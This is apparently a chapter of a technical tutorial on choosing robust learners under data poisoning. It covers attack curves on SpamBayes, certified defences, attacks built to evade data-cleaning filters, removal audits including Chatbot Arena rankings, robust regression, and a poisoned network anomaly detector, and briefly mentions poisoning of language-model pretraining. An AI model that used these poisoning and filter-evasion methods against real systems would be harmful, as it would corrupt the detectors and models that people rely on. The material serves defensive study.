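Tests need repeating because small gaps between learners are often noise. If a learner's error has a standard deviation of 2 percentage points across seeds, and each of two learners is run five times, the difference between their average errors has a standard error of 2 × √(2/5), or 1.3 points. A one-point gap is then weak evidence that one learner is better. When an analyst tries twenty attacks and picks the most damaging, chance inflates that attack's measured damage. Running it again on fresh seeds gives an estimate without this bias.

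The plotted curve is a lower bound on the true worst-case curve. An attacker allowed to change 5% of the data can choose to change only 3%, so the true curve never falls as ε rises. If the measured curve falls, the attack at the larger budget was a poor one, and the analyst should use the higher error from the smaller budget at that point too. The curve also gives an upper bound on the threshold breakdown point. If a company can accept losing at most 1% of its legitimate mail, and an attack with ε = 0.5% makes a filter lose more than that, the filter's breakdown point is at most 0.5%.

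### SpamBayes

Nelson's tests of SpamBayes produced an early example of such a curve. He drew inboxes of 10,000 messages, half of them spam, from a public collection of 92,189 emails. He then added attack messages in steps, from 0.1% to 10% of the training set, and retrained the filter at each step. He split each inbox into ten parts and held out one part at a time, so that every message was used for testing.

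At ε = 1%, the whole-vocabulary attack from the opening section made the filter misclassify 96% of legitimate mail. The Usenet attack from that section, which used a list of 25,000 words, reached 19%, and a longer Usenet list of 90,000 words reached 37%. An attack based on an English dictionary reached 18%, so an analyst who tried only that attack would have underestimated the damage by a factor of about five.

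The choice of unit also changes how alarming the curve looks. When the attack with 25,000 words made up 2% of the messages, it contained about 1.8 times as many words as all the original training mail, or 64% of the combined total. A limit on message length would help, but an attacker could split the word list over more messages.

#### Rejecting harmful messages

Nelson also tested a defence called "reject on negative impact". It trains the filter on small samples of trusted mail with and without each new message, then compares the two versions on other messages with known labels. If adding the new message lowers accuracy much more than an ordinary message does, the defence discards it. The table shows results for inboxes of about 1,000 messages with 1% attack mail. The figures count only legitimate mail that SpamBayes recognised as legitimate, not mail it marked as spam or "unsure". In the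 last two rows, the attacker wants to block one particular email and knows some or all of its words.

| Attack | Recognised without the defence | Recognised with the defence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 95% |
| Whole vocabulary | 4.6% | 95% |
| Usenet words | 47% | 95% |
| English dictionary | 66% | 95% |
| One target email, half its words known | 5.8% | 19% |
| One target email, all its words known | 0% | 21% |

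The defence rejected every message in the three broad attacks. When there was no attack, it discarded about 3% of ordinary messages. This lowered accuracy on legitimate mail by two points but raised the share of spam caught from 80% to 87%. The defence also takes a lot of computing, since every new message requires several rounds of training, and it may reject the first examples of a new kind of spam.

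The defence was much less effective against targeted attacks. It removed only a quarter of the attack messages even when the attacker knew every word of the target email, because messages aimed at one future email rarely change how the filter classifies the mail used for the comparison. Its perfect record against broad attacks is also weaker evidence than it looks, because Nelson designed those attacks against SpamBayes without the defence, and because the defence judges each message alone and could miss messages that do serious harm only in combination.

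### Bounding the damage from both sides

A failed attack is stronger evidence that a learner is robust if there is also an upper limit on the damage any attack could do. Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, calculated such limits for particular data sets. Their learner was a linear SVM with a filter that discards training examples too far from the average of their class. The attacker adds r false examples for every clean one, so the false share of the training data is ε = r/(1 + r).

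The upper bound has a short derivation. Take any parameters θ that the SVM could have chosen. The SVM minimises the total loss, so the total at the parameters it learns is no larger than the total at θ. Since losses are never negative, the loss on the clean examples alone is no larger than the total either. The trained model's average loss on clean data is therefore at most

(average clean loss at θ) + r × (largest loss at θ of any example that passes the filter).

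This bound holds for every attack that only adds data, and the analyst can search for the θ that minimizes it. The SVM's hinge loss is at least 1 on every mistake, so the bound also limits the error rate. For example, suppose r = 0.03, θ has an average clean loss of 0.05, and no example that passes the filter has a loss above 2. The error rate is then at most 0.05 + 0.03 × 2 = 0.11, or 11%. If examples with a loss of 10 can pass, the bound rises to 35%.

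The search for θ also produces a concrete attack, which gives a lower bound. The two bounds were nearly equal on image data but far apart on text. The upper bound assumes that the error on clean training data is close to the error on new data, and that the filter removes few important clean examples. It also requires a clean data set, so it can be used to compare designs but not to certify a model already trained on suspect data.

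#### What the filter knows

Steinhardt and colleagues first gave the filter the true class averages, which no real defender has. They tested two image tasks, telling the digit 1 from 7 and telling dogs from fish. Even with r = 0.3 (ε = 23%), no attack they tried raised the error above 4%, and the upper bounds were 7% and 10%. Learners trained on reviews from the film site IMDB were far more vulnerable. With r = 0.03, an attack raised the error from 12% to 23% even with this filter. The reviews contain almost 90,000 different words, many of them irrelevant, so a false review can do a lot of damage without being unusually far from its class average.

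Results with the ideal filter also understated the damage that attacks could do on the image tasks. When the filter estimated the class averages from the corrupted data, an attack with r = 0.3 raised the error from about 1% to 40% for the digits and 22% for the dogs and fish, because the false examples had shifted those averages. For the digits, the bound on the loss stayed at or below 0.12 up to r = 0.05, so the realistic filter is adequate if an analyst expects 5% of the data to be false, but nearly useless at 23%.

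### Attacks that anticipate the filter

The same team later tested five common data-cleaning filters on linear SVMs and found that they stopped every earlier attack the team tried. The team then designed new attacks to evade the filters, coordinating the false examples so that none looked unusual on its own. With r = 0.03, and with each filter discarding the most suspicious 5% of each class, these attacks raised the error from 3% to 24% on Enron spam and from 12% to 29% on the IMDB reviews. On the Enron data, an attack from the 2017 work had reached only 10% error against one of these filters, to which it had not been adapted. Testing with only that attack would have put the worst-case error at less than half of what the new attacks showed was possible.

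These attacks used full knowledge of the learner and the test emails. Without the test emails, the strongest attack still reached 19%. If the defender trained with a loss function the attacker did not expect, the filter that removes poorly fitted examples prevented much of the damage. An analyst can plot one curve for each level of attacker knowledge, but the choice of learner should not depend on the attacker guessing the loss function wrong.

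Both studies are now old, and they covered only linear classifiers. Tests from 2025 and 2026 use much larger models but not always stronger attackers. In the pretraining experiments by Souly and colleagues, attacks with 100 poisoned documents failed, but this does not prove that 100 are harmless, since a better set of documents might have worked. The attack that Ghitu and Wicker tried on their vote of 20 models did not take the vote into account, so its 5.7% success rate is only a lower bound on how vulnerable the vote is, as 10% was for the Enron filter.

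### Removal audits

A simulated attack requires someone to invent false data. In a removal audit, the analyst instead looks for the smallest set of real examples whose deletion reverses a conclusion, such as the sign of an effect. Checking every possible set would take too long. *Approximations to worst-case data dropping* (Huang, Burt and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a microcredit trial with 16,500 households, where checking every set of 16 at one second each would take over 10⁴⁶ years.

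Broderick, Giordano and Meager proposed a fast approximation in *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric* (2020):

1. Fit the model to all the data.
2. Use the influence function to estimate how much deleting each row would change the result.
3. Add up the largest estimates in the direction that threatens the conclusion, until the total is enough to reverse it.
4. Delete those rows and fit the model again.

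If the conclusion reverses in step 4, the finding is certain, even if the estimates were rough. In the microcredit trial, deleting 15 households (0.09%) gave a statistically significant result of the opposite sign. *Could dropping a few cells change the takeaways from differential expression?* (2023) applies the method to gene data and notes that the approximation works best for small sets.

#### What a small set means

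A result can depend on a small set of points even when the data are clean. Suppose 10,000 clean measurements have a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 0.02, which is two standard errors above zero, just enough to be significant. Deleting the 72 highest values, or 0.72%, brings the mean to zero. With a million measurements and a mean of 0.002, also two standard errors above zero, deleting the highest 0.06% is enough. Small effects in noisy data are always fragile in this sense, even when they are significant. *Testing Most Influential Sets* (2025) points out that earlier methods measured how much a result changes but gave little guidance on how to interpret the change.

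#### When the approximation fails

The approximation can miss the rows that matter most. For example, three points at x = 1, 2 and 3 lie on a line through the origin with a slope of −1. Adding an outlier at x = 100, y = 100 changes the least-squares slope to 0.997. The outlier pulls the line so close to itself that its remaining error is tiny. Its estimated influence is that error multiplied by a term for its position, so the approximation predicts that deleting the outlier would lower the slope by 0.003, when it would actually lower it by about 2.

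Calculating the exact effect of each single deletion solves this problem, but it doesn't reveal the combined effect of two such outliers at the same place. Deleting either one alone lowers the slope by only 0.001, because the other keeps the line almost where it was, but deleting both lowers the slope by 2. Statisticians call this masking, and it also affects the summed influence estimates discussed earlier.

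Huang and colleagues found the same failures in more realistic data. In one test, ten distant points reversed the downward trend of 1,000 others, changing the slope from −0.99 to 0.52. Both the influence approximation and the sum of exact single deletions selected a mixture of outliers and ordinary points to delete, and the slope stayed positive after refitting. A greedy search, which deletes the most influential point, refits and repeats, found all ten. When it used exact single deletions, it passed every test in the paper, although an adversary can construct data on which it fails.

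#### Proven minimums

Any search, greedy or not, gives only an upper limit on the number of deletions needed. *Towards Practical Robustness Auditing for Linear Regression* (2023) therefore treats lower limits as crucial. Earlier methods had given no useful lower limit for data with four or more dimensions, but Rubinstein and Hopkins (2024), in *Robustness Auditing for Linear Regression*, calculated lower limits for 14 published regressions with up to 209 coefficients. In a regression on whether democracies publish more accurate growth figures than dictatorships, deleting 110 of the 3,895 rows reverses the conclusion, and deleting fewer than 29 cannot. The calculation took 25 seconds. For one regression in a study of cash transfers, both limits were five rows out of 4,543, so five is the exact number needed.

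The lower limits hold for any data set, but they are close to the true minimum only when the data are reasonably well behaved. They apply to least squares and methods built from it. Data set size is becoming less of an obstacle for searches. *Finding Most Influential Sets* (2026) reports a method that handles millions of rows on a single processor thread.

#### Rankings of language models

Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare two anonymous chatbot answers and vote for the better one, ranks models with the Bradley–Terry formula. Each model i has a score θᵢ, and the probability that it beats model j is

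1 / (1 + e^(θⱼ − θᵢ)).

The ranking uses the scores that best fit all the votes. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) audited such rankings with the influence approximation and confirmed every reversal by refitting the scores. Deleting two of 57,477 votes swapped the top two models, both versions of GPT-4.

In both votes, a GPT-4 version had lost to a model ranked below 40th. An audit finds such upsets because each vote pulls a model's score by the difference between the result and the predicted probability of a win. A loss pulls by 0.95 if the model had a 95% chance of winning, but by only 0.5 if the match was even.

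Changing the ranking on MT-bench, which uses 80 carefully designed questions and expert judges, required deleting 92 of 3,355 votes. Huang and colleagues suggest that the experts and the questions may explain why it took so many. But MT-bench compared only six models, and the number of deletions needed depends strongly on the gap between the top scores, so the comparison with Chatbot Arena does not isolate the effect of vote quality. The two deletions that changed Chatbot Arena's ranking mainly show that its top two models were practically tied. The table compares these audits with three of the regressions.

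| Conclusion | Rows or votes | Fewest deletions found | Proven minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of cash transfers, one regression | 4,543 | 5 | 5 |
| Accuracy of growth figures | 3,895 | 110 | 29 |
| Effect of health insurance on one health measure | 23,361 | 149 | 40 |
| First place on Chatbot Arena, human votes | 57,477 | 2 | Not calculated |
| First place in web design (Webdev Arena) | 10,501 | 18 | Not calculated |
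| First place on MT-bench, human votes | 3,355 | 92 | Not calculated |

### Deletion is weaker than corruption

An attacker who can only delete data cannot introduce false values. Deleting any one of the ten temperature readings moves their mean by at most 0.24 degrees, while replacing one can move it by any amount. A removal audit would therefore rate the mean as stable, even though its breakdown point is the lowest possible. The audit measures how firmly one data set supports one conclusion, and it should not be used to choose a learner for data that others can falsify.

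For votes, the difference between reversing and deleting depends on the match. Reversing a vote always changes the pull on a model's score by 1. If the vote was an upset that the formula gave a 5% chance, deleting it changes the pull by 0.95, so reversing it instead gains an attacker almost nothing. In an even match, reversing a vote changes the pull twice as much as deleting it. An attacker can also invent votes. Huang and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which a few hundred added votes out of 1.7 million changed the top rankings.

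An audit with a proven minimum can guarantee that a conclusion does not depend on false rows an attacker has already added. If the attacker added at most k rows and no deletion of up to k rows reverses the conclusion, the clean rows support it too, because deleting the false rows is one of the deletions the audit covers. For the growth figures, 28 invented rows could not have produced the published result. The argument fails if the attacker replaced rows, because deleting the false ones does not bring back the originals. It also fails without a proven minimum, as with MT-bench, where deleting fewer than the 92 votes found may be enough to reverse the result.

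## Choosing the learner

An analyst who has measured several learners can narrow the choice in four steps:

1. Drop every learner whose breakdown point is not clearly above the largest plausible ε.
2. Among the rest, compare the largest error an attacker can cause at that ε.
3. Compare their precision on clean data.
4. Compare computing time, and check that software can find the fit that the guarantees describe.

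Precision comes after damage because more data improves precision and does nothing about bias. In a small sample, however, the analyst should add the two errors together. Take normally distributed readings with a spread of 1 and ε = 0.1. The median has a maximum bias of 0.14 and a variance of 1.57/n, while Huber's estimator with the usual cap has 0.18 and 1.05/n. Adding the squared bias to the variance gives Huber's estimator the smaller worst-case total below about 40 readings and the median above that. (This ignores the effect of the corruption on the variances.)

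The measure to use in step 2 depends on what the attacker wants.

| Attacker's goal | Measure that should decide |
|---|---|
| Make an estimate or a model worse in general | Maximum bias, or worst-case error for a classifier, at the chosen ε |
| Push the damage past a fixed limit, such as 1% of legitimate mail lost | Threshold breakdown point |
| Change one particular prediction | Certified accuracy at the expected number of changed examples |
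| Plant a backdoor | Success of simulated attacks, by number of poisoned examples |
| Get past a detector | Share of attacks missed at a fixed rate of false alarms |
| Overturn a finding by adding rows | Proven minimum from a removal audit |
| Shift every value slightly | Adversarial influence function |

A learner can do well against one attacker goal and badly against another. Splitting the data among hundreds of models protects individual predictions, but it lowers accuracy and helps little against an attacker who only wants to raise the average error. If several goals are plausible, setting a limit for each is safer than averaging the rankings, because the attacker will choose the goal that the learner defends against worst.

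### Efficiency

The efficiency of an estimator is the variance of the best estimator for clean data divided by its own. For normal data the best estimator is the mean, whose variance is 1/n when the spread is 1. The *Short course on robust statistics* gives the variance of an estimator that balances pulls, multiplied by n, as

(average of ψ²) / (average of ψ′)²,

where ψ is the pull of a data point and ψ′ its slope. For Huber's estimator with a cap of 1.345, the average squared pull is 0.710 and the average slope is 0.821, so the formula gives 1.053 and the efficiency is 1/1.053, or 95%. It therefore needs only about 5% more clean readings than the mean for the same precision. The median, which needs 57% more, has an efficiency of 64%.

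Huber also worked out which cap keeps the variance lowest in the worst case. It solves

2φ(c)/c − 2Φ(−c) = ε/(1 − ε),

where φ is the standard normal density. At ε = 0.1 the solution is 1.14, which lowers the efficiency on clean data to 92% and the worst-case variance from 1.50/n to 1.49/n. Fine-tuning the cap is hardly worth the trouble. The calculation also assumes that the false values fall evenly on both sides of the centre, and an attacker has no reason to arrange them that way.

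### Four regression estimators at ε = 0.1

Suppose an analyst has to choose among least squares, Huber's loss, least trimmed squares and an MM-estimator, and expects up to 10% false rows. Berrendero, Mendes and Tyler (2007), in *On the maximum bias functions of MM-estimates and constrained M-estimates of regression*, call the MM-estimator arguably the most popular regression estimator with a high breakdown point. It works in two steps:

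1. Fit an S-estimator, which picks the coefficients that give the errors the smallest spread s. Here s is the number that makes the average of ρ₁(error/s) equal to a constant b. The function ρ₁ rises from 0 to 1 and then stays flat, so no error can count for more than 1.
2. Keep s fixed and pick the coefficients that minimise the average of ρ₂(error/s), where ρ₂ has the same shape but rises more slowly.

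The first step alone determines the breakdown point, which is the smaller of b and 1 − b, while the second alone determines the precision on clean data. With Tukey's bisquare functions and b = 1/2, ρ₁ is flat beyond 1.55 times the spread of the clean errors. The S-estimator therefore gives no weight to about 12% of the clean rows and little weight to many others, so its efficiency is only 29%. If ρ₂ is flat only beyond 4.68 times the spread, the second step raises the efficiency to 95% and the breakdown point stays near one half.

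#### Why the maximum bias can still be large

Suppose the clean inputs and the noise are normal with a spread of 1. The attacker adds 10% false rows at very distant inputs, all lying exactly on a wrong line whose slope is off by B. Under the true fit, these rows have enormous errors, which raise the S-estimator's measure of spread from 1 to 1.15. Under the wrong fit, they have no error, and the measure is 0.864 · √(1 + B²). The S-estimator selects the wrong fit whenever this is below 1.15, which holds for any B up to 0.88.

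In the second step, the wrong fit removes the full loss of 1 on every false row but raises the loss on the clean rows. Because ρ₂ rises slowly, this increase outweighs the reduction only when B reaches about 1.25. A true slope of 2 could then come out as 0.75. The wide ρ₂ that makes the estimator precise on clean data also means that a wrong fit adds little loss on the clean rows. Berrendero and colleagues prove that, under a condition that usually holds, the MM-estimator's maximum bias is larger than that of the S-estimator it starts from.

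The values in the table come from their formulas and, for least trimmed squares, from the same comparison of a true and a wrong fit. The last column is the typical error of the whole coefficient vector with ten inputs and 1,000 clean rows.

| Estimator | Breakdown point | Maximum bias at ε = 0.1 | Efficiency | Typical error on clean data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 0 | Unlimited | 100% | 0.10 |
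| Huber's loss | 0 | Unlimited | 95% | 0.10 |
| Least trimmed squares, keeping half the rows | 1/2 | 1.02 | 7% | 0.37 |
| S-estimator, b = 1/2 | 1/2 | 0.88 | 29% | 0.19 |
| S-estimator, b = 1/4 | 1/4 | 1.00 | 76% | 0.11 |
| MM-estimator | 1/2 | 1.25 | 95% | 0.10 |

If the attacker can change inputs, the first step eliminates least squares and Huber's loss. Of the two candidates left, least trimmed squares has the lower maximum bias, but it needs about 14 times as many clean rows as least squares for the same precision. The S-estimator with b = 1/2 has a lower maximum bias than least trimmed squares and needs fewer clean rows, so at this ε there is little reason to use least trimmed squares except as a starting point for another method.

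The choice between the MM-estimator and an S-estimator depends on how the false rows arise. Accidental errors will hardly ever lie together on one wrong line, so the MM-estimator's worst case is unlikely and its greater precision makes it the better choice. If an attacker can write whole rows, the S-estimator with b = 1/4 seems better, because it limits the bias to 1.00 and loses almost no precision in this example. Its breakdown point is still two and a half times the expected ε. The worst-case bias given for the MM-estimator assumes that the fit reaches the global minimum of the second loss, but software usually searches downhill from the S-estimate and may stop at a nearer local minimum with less bias.

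Berrendero and colleagues favour a less well-known alternative, the constrained M-estimator, which estimates the coefficients and the spread together, subject to the same limit on the average loss as the S-estimator. For normal data, they show how to build one that is considerably more efficient than a given S-estimator and whose maximum bias is never larger, and is smaller at some ε.

If the attacker can change only the labels, Huber's loss becomes the natural choice. Its maximum bias is then about 0.15 for normal inputs, provided the analyst sets its cap with a robust estimate of the noise. It also has an efficiency of 95% and is quick to fit. Least absolute deviations lowers the maximum bias to 0.11, but its efficiency is only 64%.

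Most of the methods in the table take too long to compute when there are many coefficients. Least trimmed squares, S-estimators and MM-estimators all start from random subsets of the rows, and with 50 coefficients they require an impractical number of starts. Lecué and Lerasle point out that median-of-means versions of standard algorithms can run faster than the originals, but these tolerate far fewer false rows.

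### When ε is unknown

Many robust estimators need ε as a setting. If the analyst sets it below the true corruption fraction, the guarantee no longer holds. For example, when 10% of the values are false and high, trimming 5% from each end of the data leaves half of the false values in the average. A setting that is too high gives a valid but less accurate estimate. When the analyst sets the spectral filter for a corruption fraction β, its error is of the order of β√(log(1/β)), which is 0.25 for β = 0.2 and 0.04 for β = 0.02. Allowing for 20% corruption when the true figure is 2% therefore makes the guarantee about six times weaker than necessary.

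The median avoids the problem, since its definition does not involve ε. For estimators that do need it, Jain, Orlitsky and Ravindrakumar (2022), in *Robust estimation algorithms don't need to know the corruption level*, give a general remedy, a form of what statisticians call Lepski's method:

1. Run the estimator for a series of values β, from its breakdown point downwards.
2. For each β, note the error f(β) that the estimator guarantees if the true fraction is at most β.
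3. Choose the smallest β whose estimate lies within f(β) + f(β′) of the estimate for every larger value β′.

Suppose runs at β = 0.2, 0.1, 0.05 and 0.025 have guaranteed errors of at most 0.8, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1 degrees, and return estimates of 20.3, 20.1, 20.0 and 21.5 degrees. The last two estimates differ by 1.5 degrees, but their guarantees allow a difference of at most 0.3, so the method rejects the last estimate and returns 20.0. If the true ε is 0.08, the run at β = 0.1 was valid, so the truth lies within 0.4 degrees of 20.1. The test in step 3 allowed the chosen estimate to differ from 20.1 by at most 0.6 degrees, so its error is at most 1.0 degree.

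In general, the error is at most three times the guarantee for the smallest β on the list that is at least ε. Choosing a point within the guaranteed distance of every accepted estimate reduces the factor to two. Jain and colleagues prove that no method using only these estimates can do better in general. If each β is 1.1 times the next, covering the range from 0.5 down to 0.001 takes about 66 runs.

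The method weakens the error guarantee on clean data. *All-In-One Robust Estimator of the Gaussian Mean* (2020) applies it to an estimator that is as precise as the mean when there is no corruption, but the error bound triples, so the adapted version is no longer as precise as the mean. *Robust subgaussian estimation of a mean vector in nearly linear time* (2019) uses the method to choose the number of blocks for median-of-means. There, the analyst must know the overall size of the covariance, and the proof requires at least 300 blocks per outlier, which allows at most 33 outliers among 10,000 points.

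Adapting to an unknown ε is impossible if the spread of the clean data is also completely unknown. Jain and colleagues show this with two sources. In the sensor example, the first might be a sensor that always reads 20, except that an attacker has changed a tenth of its readings to 41. The second might be a clean sensor that reads 20 nine times out of ten and 41 otherwise. Both produce the same data, but the true mean is 20 for the first and 22.1 for the second, so no estimator can be right about both. Knowing an upper limit on either ε or the spread is enough to restore the usual guarantee.

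#### Why confidence intervals adapt badly

Lepski's method gives a good estimate but doesn't show how accurate it is. In the example, the method chose β = 0.05 while the true ε was 0.08, so the analyst could not safely use the guarantee of 0.2 degrees as the margin of error that a confidence interval requires.

If ε is known, the median gives a short interval. According to Luo and Gao (2024), in *Adaptive Robust Confidence Intervals*, a 95% interval for normal data with a spread of 1 extends

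2.57 · (1.36/√n + ε)

on either side of the median when n is large and ε small. If the analyst knows only that ε is at most 5%, the best possible length of an interval that adapts to the true value is of the order

1/√(log n) + 1/√(log(1/ε)).

The first term remains even when every reading is correct. To halve it, the analyst would have to raise n to the fourth power, for example from 10,000 readings to 10¹⁶.

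The reason is that clean data can look exactly like corrupted data with a different centre. Suppose a million clean readings are centred at 0, with an ordinary 95% interval of ±0.002. A source centred at 0.01, with 5% false readings added, can produce the same distribution everywhere except more than 5.1 standard deviations above zero, and a million clean readings will probably include none that high. To rule out a smaller shift, the analyst needs readings even further out, which quickly become extremely rare. Luo and Gao show that this is why an interval's length depends on the shape of the distribution, and that intervals shrink faster when the tails are lighter.

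They also give an explicit interval whose width is of the best possible order. This adaptive interval uses quantiles at many levels and doesn't require a value for ε. Its formula gives roughly ±0.62 for 10,000 clean readings and ±0.45 for a million. Setting ε = 0.05 in the median's interval gives ±0.16 for 10,000 readings, and that interval is the shorter of the two at any realistic sample size. The adaptive interval is better only in the limit, so in practice it is sensible to justify an upper bound on ε and use it, or to publish the median's interval for several values of ε.

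Other settings vary a good deal:

- With many columns the problem gets harder to compute as well. Diakonikolas, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Robust Confidence Sets in High Dimensions*, replace the interval with a region that contains the true mean. Its best diameter follows the same formula with n/d in place of n. For a statistical query algorithm to reach a diameter of about 1/√m, it needs either exponentially many queries or about d^m examples, up to a constant in the exponent, so halving the diameter multiplies the exponent by four.
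- A weaker attacker helps only partly. *Adaptive Confidence Intervals in Efron's Gaussian Two-Groups Model* (2026) assumes that false readings may have any centre but carry the same random measurement noise as the rest. Intervals that adapt are still longer by a power of n. If the noise level is unknown too, none can be shorter than the order of σ/n^(1/8), which for n = 10,000 is 0.32σ, compared with 0.01σ for the usual σ/√n.
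- For data on a network in which an attacker controls some of the nodes, Cho, Luo and Gao (2025), in *Robust Confidence Intervals for a Binomial Proportion*, prove that intervals cannot adapt at all. Estimates of the network's connection rate are as accurate there as estimates of an ordinary proportion.
- Regression is an exception if the corruption affects only the noise in the labels. Xie, Gao and Lafferty (2025), in *Confidence Intervals for Linear Models with Arbitrary Noise Contamination*, construct an interval for each coefficient whose length is of the order 1/(√n(1 − ε)), as good as if ε were known.

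### Choosing between models on corrupted validation data

Analysts usually compare trained models on a holdout set, a part of the data kept out of training. If the holdout set comes from the same corrupted source, the comparison can favour the wrong model. Suppose it contains 950 clean emails and 50 with false labels. Filter A misclassifies 38 of the clean emails (4%), and filter B misclassifies 76 (8%). B has learned the attacker's pattern, so its outputs match all 50 false labels, while A's match none. The analyst counts 88 mistakes for A and 76 for B, and picks B. As in the earlier bound for networks, false examples can hide an advantage on clean data of up to ε/(1 − ε), which is 5.3 percentage points here.

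A corrupted holdout set is especially problematic for choosing a robust learner, because a robust learner is supposed to avoid fitting false data, and scoring on that set counts each false label it doesn't fit as a mistake. Using the set can also lead to the wrong settings, such as a trimming share that is too small.

How the analyst splits the data also matters. If the holdout set is always the last tenth of the file and the attacker knows this, false rows that make up 5% of the data can fill half of the holdout set. Splitting at random after the corruption prevents this, but it does not restore the usual guarantees, which require the holdout examples to be independent of the models. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* points out that this independence fails under strong contamination, because an attacker who sees the whole sample can coordinate changes across both parts.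 The paper proves that a more careful procedure can still turn a learner that does well on average into one that almost always succeeds. The procedure increases the data and time required by a factor polynomial in 1/α, where α is the extra error the analyst accepts.

#### What robust scores can repair

With an unbounded loss, a single false label can change which model scores better. Suppose model A has an average squared error of 1.0 on 999 clean rows and model B has 1.5. The remaining row has a false label of 1,000, for which A predicts 20 and B predicts 30. That row adds about 960 to A's average and 941 to B's, so B appears better. Dropping each model's few largest losses before averaging, or using a median-of-means score with enough blocks, puts A ahead again.

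Neither score helps in the email example. Every mistake counts as 1, so dropping the 50 largest losses removes 50 mistakes from each filter, leaving 38 for A and 26 for B. Lecué and Lerasle note that counting mistakes already limits how far corrupted points can shift any classifier's measured error, to at most 2ε. A robust average cannot remove a shift of that size. Trimming also has a drawback on clean data, because a model that fails completely on a rare group of customers may look excellent once the largest losses are gone.

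A small trusted sample can settle such cases. Suppose the two filters disagree on 10% of clean emails and their error rates differ by four points. With m trusted emails, the standard error of the measured difference is about √(0.098/m), so the difference is twice its standard error when m is about 250. Someone has to check by hand only the 25 or so emails on which the filters disagree, since the others do not affect the comparison. But the emails must be drawn at random from a source that the attacker cannot influence, and the comparison cannot reveal a backdoor if none of them contains its trigger.

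Trusted data also help narrow confidence intervals. About 145 trusted readings give a margin of ±0.16, as does the median of 10,000 readings when up to 5% of them may be false.

### The network anomaly detector

Nelson and his colleagues faced this kind of choice with the monitor that detects floods of traffic. They tested it on 2004 data from Abilene, an American research network with 12 nodes and 144 routes between them. Each week the monitor learned from the traffic volume on every link over 2,016 five-minute intervals. It treated variation along the main directions found by principal component analysis as normal, and raised an alarm when the rest of the traffic exceeded a threshold.

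An attacker who plans to flood one route can add junk traffic to it during the training week. This increases the variance along the route and turns the principal directions towards it, so the later flood resembles normal variation. Nelson assumed that the attacker could add traffic but not delay or remove any. He measured the attacker's budget as the increase in average volume on the affected links, whereas ε is a share of the training examples. He considered three attackers with different levels of knowledge. The first adds fixed amounts at random times. The second sees the volume on one link and adds most when it is already high. The third knows the traffic on every link, including future traffic, which is unrealistic but useful as a limit.

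The robust version looks for directions that maximise the median distance from the median, a measure of spread with a breakdown point of one half. The variance, which the original version maximises, has a breakdown point of zero. Nelson also had to replace the alarm threshold, because the old one assumed normally distributed errors and would have flagged far too much ordinary traffic with the robust directions. He set the new threshold using the median and the same robust measure of spread, so that a few extreme values would have little effect on it.

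| Corruption of the training data | Floods missed by the ordinary version | Floods missed by the robust version |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.67% | Nearly the same |
| 10% more traffic, attacker sees one link | 28% | About half as many |
| 10% more traffic, attacker knows all links | 38% | Little affected |
| 2% more traffic each week, for ten weeks | Over 50% | Under 20% |
| 5% more traffic each week, for three weeks | 50% | Rises at first, then falls |

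The last two rows describe an attacker who raises the volume slowly, so that each week's monitor accepts most of the junk as training data for the next. The attacker had to add about 18% to make the ordinary version miss half of all floods within a single week. Under slow schedules, the ordinary version rejected about 5% of the junk and the robust version about 9%. The robust version rejected a growing share when the volume rose faster, so the attack lost strength after a few weeks. Nelson ran these tests on simulated traffic because the real traffic changed so much from week to week that the ordinary version often did badly even without an attack.

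Nelson compared the robust and ordinary versions of the detector across all possible thresholds, using a score that is 1 for a perfect detector and 0.5 for guessing. On clean traffic, the robust version's average score was slightly lower. With 5% added traffic its average was higher, and at 20% the ordinary version was close to guessing. On the few routes where the ordinary version did better under attack, both scored close to 1.

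These results probably understate how much an attacker could do to the robust version. Nelson designed the strongest attack against ordinary principal component analysis, and it was the weakest against the robust version, where the crude attack with random timing worked better. He left open what the worst attack on the robust version would be. However, the comparison favoured the ordinary version, because he used the two weeks on which it performed best. The robust version is the better choice for an operator who thinks someone might add even 5% to the training traffic, and the operator loses very little if no attack comes.
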